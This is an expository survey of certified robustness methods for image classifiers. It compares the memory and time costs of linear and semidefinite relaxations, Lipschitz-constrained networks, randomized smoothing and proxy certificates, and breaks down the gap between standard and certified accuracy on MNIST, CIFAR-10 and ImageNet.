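Webb, Rainforth and colleagues (2018) used Wong and Kolter's linear relaxation in *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness* and ran out of memory on a network with only about 4,800 hidden units. The relaxation needs extra coefficients for every unstable ReLU, so its memory use depends on the weights and ε as well as the size of the network.

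Webb and colleagues trained the network on MNIST for 100 epochs (passes over the training data) in the ordinary way, then for another 100 on the certified loss. During the first 50 epochs of certified training, they raised the radius from 0.01 to 0.1. They saved a copy of the network after each epoch and tried to certify 50 test images on a selection of the copies. At ε = 0.2 and ε = 0.3, the GPU ran out of memory for every copy they tested. At ε = 0.1, it ran out only for copies from before epoch 32, presumably because training had by then made enough units stable. Webb and colleagues say this kind of training starts from a small radius because many units are unstable early on.

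Their own method didn't need that much memory. It estimates what share of the perturbations in the ball change the prediction, using only ordinary runs of the network on sampled inputs. It gave results at all three radii, but it doesn't produce certificates. It treats any share below e^(−250) as zero, so it could miss an adversarial example in a tiny part of the ball.

### Random projections

*Scaling provable adversarial defenses* (Wong, Metzen and colleagues, 2018) introduced a way to train on an estimate of the linear bound without forming the large matrices. The exact bound needs these matrices because its last step adds up the absolute values of the coefficients in each row, so the program has to know each coefficient separately. If the step needed only the plain sum, the program could compute it by sending a single vector through the network.

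We can avoid this by using random numbers to estimate the sum of the absolute values in a row. Suppose a row contains the coefficients 3 and −4, whose absolute values sum to 7. We multiply each coefficient by an independent random number from the standard Cauchy distribution, which is bell-shaped with very heavy tails, and add the products. The result is also a Cauchy variable, and the median of its absolute value is exactly 7. We can therefore estimate the sum by repeating this with r sets of random numbers and taking the median of the r absolute results.

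The program can pass the random numbers through the linear maps instead of the full set of inputs, so it never needs the row itself. With r = 50, it stores 50 numbers for each neuron instead of 3,072. The layer of 65,536 neurons then takes 13 MB instead of 0.8 GB, though each earlier layer with unstable units needs a similar amount. Backpropagation is also more efficient, because the gradient passes only through the median entries.

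Wong and colleagues compared the exact method with random projections on a single convolutional layer. On a Titan X graphics card, the exact method ran out of memory at slightly more than 50,000 hidden units. This is consistent with storing a dense matrix, since a square matrix for 50,000 neurons takes 10 GB and the card has 12 GB. With random projections, memory grew in proportion to the number of units, and a layer with 4.2 million units took less than a second.

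The median is an estimate that can be too low, so a small training loss no longer proves that an example is robust. This doesn't affect the final certificates, because Wong and colleagues compute the exact bound at test time, when they don't have to store anything for the gradient.

Estimation reduced accuracy only slightly where the loss could be measured. On MNIST at ε = 0.1, a network with 4,804 hidden units reached a certified accuracy of 95.52% with exact training and 95.01% with 50 projections. A network with 28,064 units, also trained with 50 projections, reached 96.33%, so the larger size more than made up for the half point lost to estimation. Ten projections were enough for a test error similar to that of exact training, and the small network then needed less than 700 MB, compared with gigabytes for the earlier method. On CIFAR-10, the trained networks had up to 107,496 hidden units.

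When even the test-time bound is too large to compute exactly, a different estimator can give a bound that holds with high probability. For the small MNIST network, a 99% guarantee would take ten sets of 200 projections. This total of 2,000 is more than the 784 pixels in the image, so the estimator makes sense only for much larger networks.

### Bounding only the outputs

The large matrices come mostly from bounding the hidden neurons, which far outnumber the outputs. CROWN-IBP avoids these matrices by using IBP for the hidden neurons. On a ten-class problem, the coefficients back to the example layer then take 2.6 MB per image instead of 17 GB.

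The wider intervals from IBP make the relaxation looser. Suppose the input z to a hidden ReLU really lies between 0.5 and 1.5, but IBP gives an interval from −1 to 3. With the true interval, the program would treat the unit as stable and therefore exactly linear. With the IBP interval, it has to use the upper line 3(z + 1)/4, which allows an output of 1.5 at z = 1, where the real output is 1. The first hidden layer has no such error, because IBP is exact after one linear layer.

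CROWN-IBP also saves less time than memory. Boopathy, Weng and colleagues (2021) report in *Fast Training of Provably Robust Neural Networks by SingleProp* that it takes nine times as long to train as IBP, or about 27 times as long as ordinary training. They put the training time with linear bounds for all neurons at more than 100 times that of ordinary training. In the results they cite, CROWN-IBP reaches somewhat higher certified accuracy than IBP.

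The CROWN-IBP backward pass needs more time and memory as the number of classes grows. For Tiny ImageNet, a dataset of small photographs in 200 classes, the coefficients for the example layer would take 52 MB per image, or 6.7 GB for a batch of 128. Training has to keep a coefficient matrix like this for every layer.

Loss fusion, introduced by Xu and colleagues, removes this factor. It treats the loss as the final step of the network and bounds it directly, rather than bounding the lead over each rival and then putting those bounds into the loss. Because the loss is a single number, the backward pass carries one row of coefficients regardless of the number of classes, which takes 0.26 MB per image for the example layer. Xu and colleagues report that this made training about 100 times more efficient and allowed the first certified training with linear relaxations on Tiny ImageNet and reduced-resolution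 ImageNet.

A bound on the loss contains less information than separate bounds on the leads. A loss below log 2 proves that every lead is positive, but with many classes the loss is often higher even when every lead is positive. If the correct class leads each of 199 rivals by 1, the image is robust, yet the loss is log(1 + 199/e), or about 4.3. This matters little in training, which only requires a loss to minimise. To count certified images afterwards, an evaluator can bound the leads separately, because evaluation doesn't require a gradient.

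### SingleProp: one extra forward pass

Even IBP adds two forward passes to the ordinary one in each training step. Boopathy and colleagues' SingleProp method reduced the two extra passes to one.

SingleProp makes this saving by assuming that each interval is centred on the neuron's nominal value, which is the value it takes on the unperturbed image. The ordinary forward pass has already computed that value, so only the half-width v remains to be found. In one version of the method, an unstable ReLU with nominal input z gets the half-width (z + v)/2. In IBP, the centre can differ from the nominal value, as in the toy network, where each hidden unit's interval had centre 0.5 although its nominal output is 0.

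The resulting estimate can be too optimistic. Suppose the lead is 0.75 − ReLU(x), with x between −1 and 1. SingleProp gives the hidden unit a nominal output of 0 and a half-width of 0.5, so its estimate of the smallest lead is 0.25. The actual lead at x = 1 is −0.25, so the network is not robust. Boopathy and colleagues accept such errors because they certify the finished network with a separate, sound verifier. They also found that the interval centres lay very close to the nominal values in trained MNIST networks. A stable ReLU doesn't move the centre of its interval, so the assumption should work best in networks with few unstable units.

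The table gives their results at ε = 0.3 for MNIST and 8/255 for CIFAR-10, with IBP as the verifier. Times are in seconds per epoch.

| Network | Certified, IBP | Certified, SingleProp | Time, IBP | Time, SingleProp |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, small | 84.82% | 82.93% | 6.3 | 4.0 |
| MNIST, wide | 89.35% | 87.59% | 87.7 | 53.1 |
| CIFAR-10, small | 25.99% | 24.51% | 14.8 | 7.2 |
| CIFAR-10, large | 25.68% | 21.94% | 43.7 | 21.6 |

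SingleProp lost between 1.5 and 3.7 points of certified accuracy and trained about 1.6 to 2.1 times faster. The IBP figures for CIFAR-10 are below the 32.04% that Gowal and colleagues reported, partly because Boopathy and colleagues could not run the original 3,200 epochs and trained for 350. They infer a 1.5-fold saving in memory from counting two passes instead of three, and report no measurements of memory use. Even a saving that large is tiny compared with the difference in memory use between IBP and full linear relaxation.

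### Semidefinite relaxations

Linear relaxation still bounds each ReLU separately with two lines. Semidefinite relaxations also track the products of pairs of neurons. In the toy network, the product of the two hidden outputs is always zero because one of them is always off. The square of their sum therefore equals the sum of their squares, which is x². At ε = 1 this is at most 1, so the two outputs add up to at most 1 and the lead is at least 0.5, the true margin.

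The pairwise products of n neurons form a matrix with n² entries. The relaxation requires only that this matrix be positive semidefinite, meaning that no combination of the neurons can have a negative square. This is weaker than requiring the matrix to come from one actual set of neuron values, which would be as hard as exact verification. The relaxed problem is convex, so standard software can solve it.

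Standard solvers use interior-point methods, which need memory of order n⁴ and running time of order n⁶ for n neurons, according to *Enabling certification of verification-agnostic networks via memory-efficient semidefinite programming* (Dathathri, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2020). Ignoring constants, storing n⁴ numbers at 4 bytes each would take 4 TB for 1,000 neurons and about 74 million TB for the layer of 65,536 neurons.

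Dathathri and colleagues reduced the memory to order n by not storing the matrix. A ReLU's output must be at least zero, at least as large as its input, and equal to one of the two. They multiply each of these constraints by an adjustable penalty weight and add it to the quantity they want to bound, which is the lead of a rival class over the correct one. Any non-negative penalties give a valid bound, so the program can stop at any time and still have a proof. The number of penalties grows linearly with the number of neurons.

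Fixing the penalties leaves a quadratic function of the neuron values. The program rescales the values to lie between −1 and 1, and can then bound the function using the largest eigenvalue of a matrix M. This eigenvalue is the most that M can stretch any vector along that vector's own direction. The program can approximate it by repeatedly multiplying vectors by M. Each multiplication takes a few forward and backward passes through the network, so the program never has to store M in memory. It then adjusts the penalties to improve the bound and repeats these steps.

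They tested this on adversarially trained networks, which ordinary linear relaxations can rarely certify. On MNIST at ε = 0.1, certified accuracy rose from 1% with linear programming to 88%. On CIFAR-10 at ε = 2/255, it rose from 6% to 40%. The method uses less memory but takes more time, since each image needs many rounds of passes. *SDP-CROWN* (Chiu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports that semidefinite methods remain too slow for networks with more than about 10,000 neurons, even with specialised solvers of this kind.

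Chiu and colleagues tried to get some of the benefit of tighter bounds with the same memory as CROWN. Their method applies to ℓ2 balls, where standard linear relaxation is weak because it computes its relaxation lines as if every coordinate could move by the full radius at once. This replaces the ball with the box around it. For an input with n coordinates, the box's corners are √n times as far from the centre as the ball's surface, or about 55 times for a CIFAR-10 image.

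SDP-CROWN keeps CROWN's slopes and uses a semidefinite relaxation of the ℓ2 ball to compute a tighter constant term. This adds one parameter per layer, whereas earlier semidefinite methods need n² for a layer of n neurons. For example, on the unit ℓ2 ball around zero, CROWN bounds −ReLU(x₁) − ReLU(x₂) from below by −x₁/2 − x₂/2 − 1, which has a minimum of about −1.71. SDP-CROWN replaces the constant −1 with about −0.71, which raises the minimum to about −1.41, the true minimum of the original function.

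The new bound is not always this close. On a small fully connected MNIST network, a full semidefinite relaxation certified 53% of the 200 test images, close to the 54% upper limit set by a PGD attack. SDP-CROWN certified only 32.5%, and a branch-and-bound verifier reached 41%. But the full relaxation took about 18 minutes per image, compared with 2.5 seconds for SDP-CROWN, and was too slow to run on any of the other eight networks in the study.

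The largest of these was a CIFAR-10 network with about 65,000 neurons. At an ℓ2 radius of 8/255, SDP-CROWN certified 63.5% of the images, and the upper limit from PGD was 72.5%. The version of CROWN it builds on certified 2.5%, and adding branch and bound raised this to at most 6%. All the networks in the comparison were trained to keep their Lipschitz constants small, so these figures don't carry over to ordinary networks. The same training also helped a much simpler method, which multiplies one number per layer to bound how fast the output can change. It certified 47.5% of the images after about one second of computation for the whole network.

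## Which certificates need little more memory than a forward pass?

The simple method that certified 47.5% of the images in about a second stores one number per layer, the largest factor by which the layer can stretch the distance between two inputs. The product of these numbers is an upper bound on the network's Lipschitz constant L, the most its output can change per unit of change in its input. The bound holds for every image, so the method computes it only once and then certifies each image with one ordinary forward pass.

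### From the logit margin to a certified radius

Suppose we know L for the vector of logits, with input and output distances both in the ℓ2 norm. A perturbation δ then moves the vector by at most L‖δ‖. The lead of the correct class over a rival shrinks fastest when one logit falls and the other rises by the same amount. If each changes by t, the lead shrinks by 2t while the vector moves by √2 t. The lead can therefore shrink by at most √2 times the distance the vector moves:

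lead at x + δ ≥ lead at x − √2 L‖δ‖

The right-hand side is positive for every rival as long as ‖δ‖ is smaller than

certified radius = logit margin / (√2 L)

At a fixed ε, the certified margin is the logit margin minus √2 Lε. Brau and colleagues also give the factor that replaces √2 in other norms. In ℓ∞ it is 2, because one logit can fall by the full L‖δ‖ while the other rises by the same amount.

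We can avoid the factor by bounding how fast each lead changes, rather than how fast the whole vector changes. *Certified Robustness via Dynamic Margin Maximization and Improved Lipschitz Regularization* (Fazlyab, Entesari and colleagues, 2023) divides the lead over each rival class by that lead's Lipschitz constant and takes the smallest result as the certified radius.

Multiplying the layer constants can make the bound very loose. In the toy network, the input weights are 1 and −1, so the first layer stretches distances by a factor of √2. The ReLUs don't stretch them, and the output weights, −1 and −1, add another factor of √2. The product is 2, but the lead, 1.5 − |x|, changes by only 1 per unit of input. At ε = 1 the certified margin is 1.5 − 2 = −0.5, as loose as the IBP bound. The product is too large because the first layer moves its two outputs in opposite directions, while the last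 layer responds most when they move in the same direction.

Fazlyab and colleagues tighten the bound by splitting each ReLU into a linear part and a remainder, ReLU(z) = z/2 + |z|/2. The linear parts merge with the surrounding weights, so terms of opposite sign can cancel. In the toy network, they add up to x/2 − x/2 = 0. The remainder changes half as fast as a ReLU and contributes ½ × √2 × √2 = 1. The total of 1 is the true constant, so the certified margin rises to the true margin of 0.5. They also prove that their bound is never looser than the product of the layer constants.

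Ordinary training does nothing to keep L small. Brau and colleagues give an example from CIFAR-10 in which a standard 56-layer network has a logit margin of 10.2 on an image, but the margin falls to zero within a distance of about 0.07. On the same image, a network with a controlled Lipschitz constant has a certified radius of about 0.24.

### Building networks with a tight bound

If no layer stretches distances, the product is at most 1 and the network is called 1-Lipschitz. The simplest way to do this is spectral normalisation, which divides each weight matrix by the largest factor by which it can stretch any vector. Vectors in directions that the matrix stretches less may still shrink at every layer, and Fazlyab and colleagues warn that a deep stack of 1-Lipschitz layers can shrink differences too much. Orthogonal matrices avoid this because they rotate or reflect vectors without changing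 their length.

The activation function matters too. If we divide both layers of the toy network by √2 to make them 1-Lipschitz, the lead becomes 1.5 − |x|/2. Its slope is only half of what the constraint allows, which makes it harder to separate nearby inputs of different classes. If we then replace the ReLUs with MaxMin, which sorts numbers in pairs and discards nothing, and change the sign of one output weight, the lead is again 1.5 − |x| and the product of the layer constants is exactly 1. *1-Lipschitz Layers Compared* (Prach, Brau et al., 2024) uses MaxMin in all its networks for a similar reason.

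Certification with such a network needs almost no extra memory, but training can need a lot. Most methods learn unconstrained parameters and convert them into a 1-Lipschitz layer at every step. Automatic differentiation then has to keep the intermediate results of the conversion. Four of the methods that Prach and colleagues compare work as follows:

- **AOL**, which Prach and Lampert (2022) introduced in *Almost-Orthogonal Layers for Efficient General-Purpose Lipschitz Networks*, shrinks each column of a matrix according to how much it overlaps with the others. The trained matrices end up close to orthogonal.
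- **SOC** applies the exponential series to a convolution and uses the first five terms during training.
- **Cayley** computes (I − A)(I + A)⁻¹, which is orthogonal if swapping the rows and columns of A reverses all its signs.
- **LOT** computes V(VᵀV)^(−1/2), using ten steps of an iterative method to find the inverse square root.

The table applies their memory formulas to the convolutional layer from the previous section, with 64 channels of 32 × 32 neurons, 3 × 3 filters and a batch of 128 images.

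| Layer | Stored for the images | Stored for the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary convolution | 34 MB | 0.15 MB |
| AOL | 34 MB | 0.7 MB |
| SOC | 168 MB | 0.15 MB |
| Cayley | 84 MB | 25 MB |
| LOT | 101 MB | 671 MB |

Cayley and LOT both work on the Fourier transform of the image, where a convolution becomes a separate matrix for each frequency. LOT's memory use for the weights therefore grows with the image size and with the square of the number of channels, and splitting the batch doesn't reduce it. For 256 channels of 56 × 56 neurons, LOT would need 33 GB per layer for the weights alone, which is still far less than the 2.2 TB for dense CROWN coefficients in the same layer.

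Iterative methods can save memory by taking fewer steps. For a common orthogonalisation algorithm, the *Technical Appendix of "1-Lipschitz Layers Compared"* (2024) reports that three steps are often enough in training, while programs use more at inference, for example 15. A trained network's weights need orthogonalising only once, since the program can save the result. SOC is slower to run because it applies several convolutions per layer.

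### Larger networks with less overhead

*Unlocking Deterministic Robustness Certification on ImageNet* (Hu, Zou and colleagues, 2023) found that several orthogonal layers didn't easily fit in memory with 224 × 224 images. It instead used GloRo, which leaves the weights unconstrained and includes the product of the layers' Lipschitz constants in the training loss. The power method can estimate each constant by repeatedly multiplying a vector by the layer's weights, which takes little memory.

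LiResNet changes the residual block, a common component that adds its input x to the output of a small network g(x). If g has Lipschitz constant K, the usual bound for the block is 1 + K, which is exact only if both parts change in the same direction. For g(x) = −x/2, the bound is 1.5 but the true constant is 0.5. LiResNet replaces g with a single convolution, which makes the whole block linear, and computes the constant of the combined map. It applies the nonlinear activation after the block. Increasing LiResNet from 6 to 18 blocks raised its certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 65.5% to 66.6%. A conventional residual network stayed at about 60%, and a plain convolutional network failed to train at 18 blocks.

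The power method approaches the true constant from below, so stopping it early can make the certified radius too large. A method that approaches the constant from above avoids this problem. Brau and colleagues describe a formal check of GloRo's reference code that found exploitable errors. In one demonstration, the code certified 98.42% of MNIST test images at an ℓ2 radius of 1.58, although adversarial examples existed within that radius.

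*LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) scaled orthogonal networks to two billion parameters by learning the orthogonal matrices directly. This removes the step that converts unconstrained matrices into orthogonal ones, so its intermediate results no longer take up memory. Ordinary gradient descent would not keep the matrices orthogonal, so training multiplies each matrix by a small rotation instead. The rotation is small enough that the first few terms of a series approximate it well, which takes at most five extra matrix multiplications per update. Once per epoch, the program corrects the accumulated error by replacing each matrix with the nearest orthogonal one.

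LipNeXt also has no convolutions. Hu and colleagues argue that a filter on a single channel preserves all distances only if it has one nonzero weight, equal to 1 or −1. Such a filter just shifts the image and possibly flips its sign. They therefore shift a quarter of the channels by one pixel, in four directions, and mix the channels with orthogonal matrices. Removing the shifts lowered standard accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 85.0% to 62.2%. On the same type of machine, a version with one billion parameters took 8.9 minutes per epoch on ImageNet, compared with 10.5 minutes for an earlier orthogonal network with 86 million parameters. The speed comes partly from 16-bit arithmetic, and Brau and colleagues point out that the guarantee then depends on rounding throughout the network.

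### Losses that enlarge the margin

A small Lipschitz constant L isn't enough if the logit margins are also small. Scaling up the logits doesn't help, because L grows in proportion. The training loss therefore has to reward margins that are large relative to L.

Lipschitz-margin training subtracts √2 Lε from the correct class's logit before computing the cross-entropy. An example is certified at ε only if the correct class still has the highest logit after this subtraction. Prach and Lampert also divide the logits by an adjustable temperature. According to Brau and colleagues, higher temperatures improve certified accuracy at large radii but lower standard accuracy more.

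GloRo adds an artificial class whose logit is the highest that any rival could reach relative to the predicted class within the ball. The prediction is certified if the artificial class doesn't have the highest logit. However, training penalizes only one rival at a time, the strongest. In the first 100 epochs on Tiny ImageNet, the strongest rival changed from one epoch to the next for more than 30% of examples, compared with about 10% on CIFAR-10.

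EMMA (Efficient Margin Maximization), the loss that Hu, Zou and colleagues designed for LiResNet, raises all rivals at once:

loss = −log [ e^(f_y) / Σ e^(f_i + ε_i K_i) ]

The sum runs over all classes, and nothing is added to the logit of the correct class y. For each rival, K_i is the Lipschitz constant of the correct class's lead over it, and ε_i is the radius at which that lead is currently certified, limited to values between 0 and ε. If the rival is ahead, ε_i is 0 and the rival enters the loss as it would in ordinary cross-entropy. If the lead is positive but not certified at ε, the added term makes the two classes tie. The gradient is computed with ε_i held constant, because otherwise the rival's logit would cancel out. Replacing GloRo's earlier loss with EMMA raised LiResNet's certified accuracy from 28.8% to 30.3% on Tiny ImageNet, but only from 66.2% to 66.3% on CIFAR-10. The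 larger gain on Tiny ImageNet is consistent with EMMA mattering more when there are many classes.

Fazlyab and colleagues add a penalty for small certified radii to the cross-entropy, but only for correctly classified examples. The certified radius is the smallest of the radii r_i for the individual rivals, so its gradient would depend on just one of them. They replace it with

R = −(1/t) log Σ e^(−t r_i)

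which includes every rival and never exceeds the certified radius. For C classes, it is too small by at most log(C − 1)/t, or 0.022 for ten classes and t = 100. The aim is to move the decision boundary away from vulnerable examples. Fazlyab and colleagues report competitive results on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Tiny ImageNet.

### Accuracy under ℓ2 perturbations

The table shows results for LiResNet and LipNeXt in percent, with the radius in the ℓ2 norm. "Extra data" means the training set also included synthetic images from a diffusion model.

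| Network and dataset | ε (ℓ2) | Standard | Certified | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiResNet, CIFAR-10, extra data | 36/255 | 82.1 | 70.1 | 12.0 |
| LipNeXt, CIFAR-10 | 36/255 | 85.0 | 73.2 | 11.8 |
| LipNeXt, CIFAR-10, extra data | 36/255 | 92.7 | 81.7 | 11.0 |
| LipNeXt, CIFAR-10, extra data | 108/255 | 92.7 | 55.8 | 36.9 |
| LipNeXt, CIFAR-100, extra data | 36/255 | 63.6 | 55.2 | 8.4 |
| LipNeXt, Tiny ImageNet | 36/255 | 45.5 | 35.0 | 10.5 |
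| LiResNet, ImageNet | 36/255 | 45.6 | 35.0 | 10.6 |
| LipNeXt, ImageNet | 36/255 | 57.0 | 41.2 | 15.8 |
| LipNeXt, ImageNet | 1 | 41.0 | 22.4 | 18.6 |

On ImageNet at 36/255, LipNeXt has a wider gap than LiResNet, but its standard and certified accuracies are both higher. A small gap can also come with low standard accuracy. On CIFAR-10 without extra data, an AOL network has a standard accuracy of 71.6%, compared with LipNeXt's 85.0%, but it certifies more of the images at 108/255 (49.0%, compared with 43.3%).

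*A Recipe for Improved Certifiable Robustness* (Hu, Leino and colleagues, 2024) reported that the leading Lipschitz networks were more likely to underfit than overfit, because it is hard to add useful capacity under the Lipschitz constraint. LipNeXt seems to have added enough capacity to overfit on CIFAR-10. Without extra data, growing it from 64 to 256 million parameters raised standard accuracy from 81.5% to 85.0% but lowered certified accuracy at 108/255 from 45.9% to 43.3%. Synthetic images helped, and the largest CIFAR-10 network, with 512 million parameters, was trained with them. Brau and colleagues cite a measurement on CIFAR-10 in which each doubling of the training set added about five points of certified accuracy, so further gains this way would soon require enormous datasets.

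### Why ℓ2 and ℓ∞ results don't compare

An ℓ2 radius of 36/255 is much more restrictive than an ℓ∞ radius of 2/255, even though the number is larger. On CIFAR-10, the ℓ2 length of a change can be about 55 times its ℓ∞ size, so a change of 2/255 in ℓ∞ can have an ℓ2 length of about 111/255. An ℓ2 certificate at 36/255 covers all ℓ∞ changes only up to about 0.65/255, while an ℓ∞ certificate at 2/255 covers all ℓ2 changes only up to 2/255.

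These conversions give valid lower bounds, but they provide little evidence about which method is better. LipNeXt's certified accuracy of 55.8% at an ℓ2 radius of 108/255 implies at least 55.8% at an ℓ∞ radius of about 1.95/255. The MTL-IBP network in the earlier table reached 64.41% at an ℓ∞ radius of 2/255, but it was trained for ℓ∞ robustness and LipNeXt for ℓ2.

Some architectures build in an ℓ∞ guarantee instead. Fazlyab and colleagues mention neurons that output the ℓ∞ distance between their input and a learned point. If no coordinate of the input changes by more than ε, that distance can't change by more than ε either, so each neuron is 1-Lipschitz in ℓ∞. SortNet generalises this with neurons that sort the coordinates' distances from the learned point and take a weighted sum, using weights whose absolute values sum to at most 1. In both architectures, the certified ℓ∞ radius is half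 the logit margin. An image is therefore certified at 8/255 if its logit margin is above 16/255, and checking this takes only a forward pass.

### Randomized smoothing

These methods depend on the architecture, and standard attention layers, the main component of transformers, have no finite Lipschitz constant. Hu, Zou and colleagues tried Lipschitz versions of attention, but the resulting networks had lower certified accuracy than LiResNet.

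Randomized smoothing works with any classifier. It adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to many copies of an image, runs the network on each copy and returns the most common prediction. Nearby images produce largely overlapping sets of noisy copies, so a small perturbation can't change the vote much. If p_A and p_B are the true vote shares of the top two classes, the certified ℓ2 radius is

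(σ/2) [ Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B) ]

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. Brau and colleagues explain that this is another Lipschitz certificate. The term in brackets is a margin between transformed vote shares, and it can change by at most 2/σ per unit of input, whatever the network.

In the toy network, the prediction changes at −1.5 and 1.5. With σ = 0.5, about 99.73% of the noisy copies around x = 0 fall between these points, so the certified radius is 1.39. The certificate applies to the smoothed classifier, which returns the majority vote, not to the original network.

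Memory use stays low because the program can run the copies in small batches and keep only the vote counts. The main drawback is the time it takes. Nobody can compute the vote shares exactly for a large network, so the program estimates them and uses a cautious statistical bound. According to Hu, Zou and colleagues, certifying one image with a 0.1% chance of error takes 100,000 extra runs of the network. Researchers therefore often test smoothing on only 500 ImageNet images, whereas LiResNet can certify all 50,000 validation images in less than a minute. Hu, Hu and Fredrikson argue that even a 0.1% error rate is too high for security-critical uses.

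In return, smoothing can give higher certified accuracy. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski, 2026) reports 56.08% on ImageNet at an ℓ2 radius of 0.14, with 2,000 copies per image. LipNeXt certifies 41.2% at almost the same radius, 36/255. The networks and types of guarantee differ, so we can't attribute the whole difference to smoothing.

### Why average certified radius can mislead

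Papers on smoothing often report the average certified radius, which counts misclassified images as having a radius of zero. Suppose one classifier certifies 80 of 100 images, each at a radius of 0.5, and another certifies 40, each at a radius of 1.2. The second has a higher average radius, 0.48 compared with 0.40, but its certified accuracy at a radius of 0.5 is 40%, half that of the first.

The smoothing formula makes this problem worse because the radius rises steeply as the vote nears unanimity. With two classes and σ = 0.5, increasing the winning share from 99% to 99.9% adds about 0.38 to the radius, the same amount as increasing it from 50% to about 78%. A training method can therefore raise the average radius by making easy images easier while neglecting hard ones.

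The extreme case is the classifier mentioned earlier that gives every image the same answer, because its vote is always unanimous. With 100,000 copies and a 0.1% error rate, its certified radius is about 3.8σ. It is correct for 10% of CIFAR-10 images, so its average radius is about 0.38σ, which grows without limit as σ increases. Certified accuracy at several fixed radii would reveal the problem, because it would never exceed 10%.

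### Proxy certificates

Zargarbashi and colleagues reduce the time needed for smoothing by replacing most of the certification work with a quick test, the proxy certificate. One simple version accepts an image if the network's highest score is above a threshold. They choose the threshold using unlabelled images from the same distribution as the future inputs, to limit how often the test accepts an input whose prediction an attacker has changed.

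The threshold must include a safety margin because the calibration images are clean and future inputs may be perturbed. Smoothing bounds how much a perturbation can increase the error rate. In one version of the method, with σ = 0.5, keeping the error rate within 5% under perturbations of radius up to 0.14 means calibrating the threshold to an error rate of about 2.7% on clean images with noise added.

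The table gives their ImageNet results at this radius, with a 5% limit. The share certified includes images that the network classifies incorrectly.

| Method | Share certified | Runs for the certificate | Total runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Randomized smoothing | 70.06% | 1,950 | 2,000 |
| Proxy alone | 56.11% | 1 | 51 |
| Proxy, then smoothing if it rejects | 72.35% | 779 | 829 |

Certification takes 1,950 times less compute with the proxy, but choosing the predicted class still requires a vote among 50 noisy copies of the image, so the total saving is about 39-fold. Using smoothing for the images the proxy rejects recovers the lost certificates but reduces the total saving to 2.4-fold.

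Unlike smoothing, which limits the chance of a wrong certificate for each image, the proxy limits the error rate to 5% only on average over future inputs and possible calibration sets. The measured error was 2.29%, but the errors could be concentrated in one class or one kind of image. A particular calibration set can also produce an error rate above 5%, and the guarantee no longer applies if the distribution of clean inputs changes.

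## How large is the gap between standard and certified accuracy?

For ReLU networks under ℓ∞ perturbations, the gap ranges from less than one percentage point on handwritten digits to about 20 points on small colour photographs. It depends on the dataset, the radius, the verifier, how carefully researchers tune each training method, and which trade-off between standard and certified accuracy they report.

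### Results on the standard benchmarks

CTBENCH is the broadest comparison under equal conditions. Mao and colleagues trained CNN7 with two adversarial methods and six certified ones: IBP, CROWN-IBP, and four that combine IBP with an attack (SABR, TAPS, STAPS and MTL-IBP). Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) give newer figures in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, which lists the accuracies of several recent MTL-IBP networks, including three CNN7 networks.

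Each cell in the table gives standard accuracy, then certified accuracy, in percent. "Best in CTBENCH" is the method with the highest certified accuracy, which is TAPS on MNIST and MTL-IBP on the other datasets.

| Training | MNIST, 0.1 | MNIST, 0.3 | CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Tiny ImageNet, 1/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 99.50 / – | 99.50 / – | 91.27 / – | 91.27 / – | 47.96 / – |
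| Adversarial (PGD) | 99.47 / ≈0 | 99.43 / ≈0 | 88.67 / ≈0 | 78.71 / ≈0 | 46.78 / ≈0 |
| IBP | 98.87 / 98.26 | 98.54 / 93.80 | 67.49 / 55.99 | 48.51 / 35.28 | 26.77 / 19.82 |
| Best in CTBENCH | 99.16 / 98.52 | 98.56 / 93.95 | 78.82 / 64.41 | 54.28 / 35.41 | 35.97 / 27.73 |
| MTL-IBP, VNN-COMP 2026 | – | – | 83.54 / 66.04 | 57.19 / 35.49 | 41.21 / 27.81 |

On MNIST at ε = 0.1, the TAPS network's standard accuracy is only 0.34 points below the ordinary network's, and the gap between its standard and certified accuracy is 0.64 points. On CIFAR-10, which is much harder, the newer methods improve on IBP in both accuracies at ε = 2/255, but even the 2026 network has a gap of 17.5 points.

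At 8/255, certified accuracy is almost the same for IBP (35.28%) and the 2026 network (35.49%). Standard accuracy is almost nine points higher in the 2026 network, so the gap between standard and certified accuracy grew from 13 to nearly 22 points.

Two methods from 2026 try to recover standard accuracy by training the network to imitate an adversarially trained "teacher". De Palma (2026) introduced CC-DIST in *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers*. It trains the network to match the teacher's values in an earlier layer, and he reports that the teacher significantly improves the trade-off between standard and certified accuracy. AD-CERT trains the network to match the teacher's outputs instead, and Melis and colleagues claim that it achieves the highest certified accuracy on several benchmarks. When they compared the two approaches in a common setup, matching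 the outputs gave up to 5.40 points more certified accuracy. That gain is measured against matching the earlier layer, so we can't add it to the MTL-IBP figures in the table.

Randomized smoothing doesn't close the gap for ℓ∞ perturbations either. Mao and colleagues cite results for an adaptive version of smoothing on CIFAR-10. Its best certified accuracy was 51.98% at 2/255 and 14.57% at 8/255, below plain IBP at both radii.

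### Where the accuracy goes

We can use the MTL-IBP results in CTBENCH to trace the drop from an ordinary network's standard accuracy to a certified network's certified accuracy. All figures are percentages.

| Benchmark | Ordinary, standard | MTL-IBP, standard | MTL-IBP, under attack | MTL-IBP, certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 99.50 | 99.18 | 98.44 | 98.37 |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 99.50 | 98.74 | 94.55 | 93.90 |
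| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 91.27 | 78.82 | 67.69 | 64.41 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 91.27 | 54.28 | 36.02 | 35.41 |
| Tiny ImageNet, 1/255 | 47.96 | 35.97 | 28.49 | 27.73 |

On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, certified accuracy is 26.86 points below the standard accuracy of a normally trained network. Certified training lowers standard accuracy by 12.45 points, and an attack succeeds on another 11.13% of the images. On the remaining 3.28%, the attack fails but the verifier cannot prove robustness, so a perfect verifier could raise certified accuracy by at most that much.

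At 8/255, the total loss is 55.86 points. The drop in standard accuracy accounts for 36.99 points and successful attacks for 18.26. The remaining 0.61 points, about 1% of the total, are undecided, so a better verifier would barely raise this network's certified accuracy. Certifying many more images at this radius requires a network that is robust on more of them.

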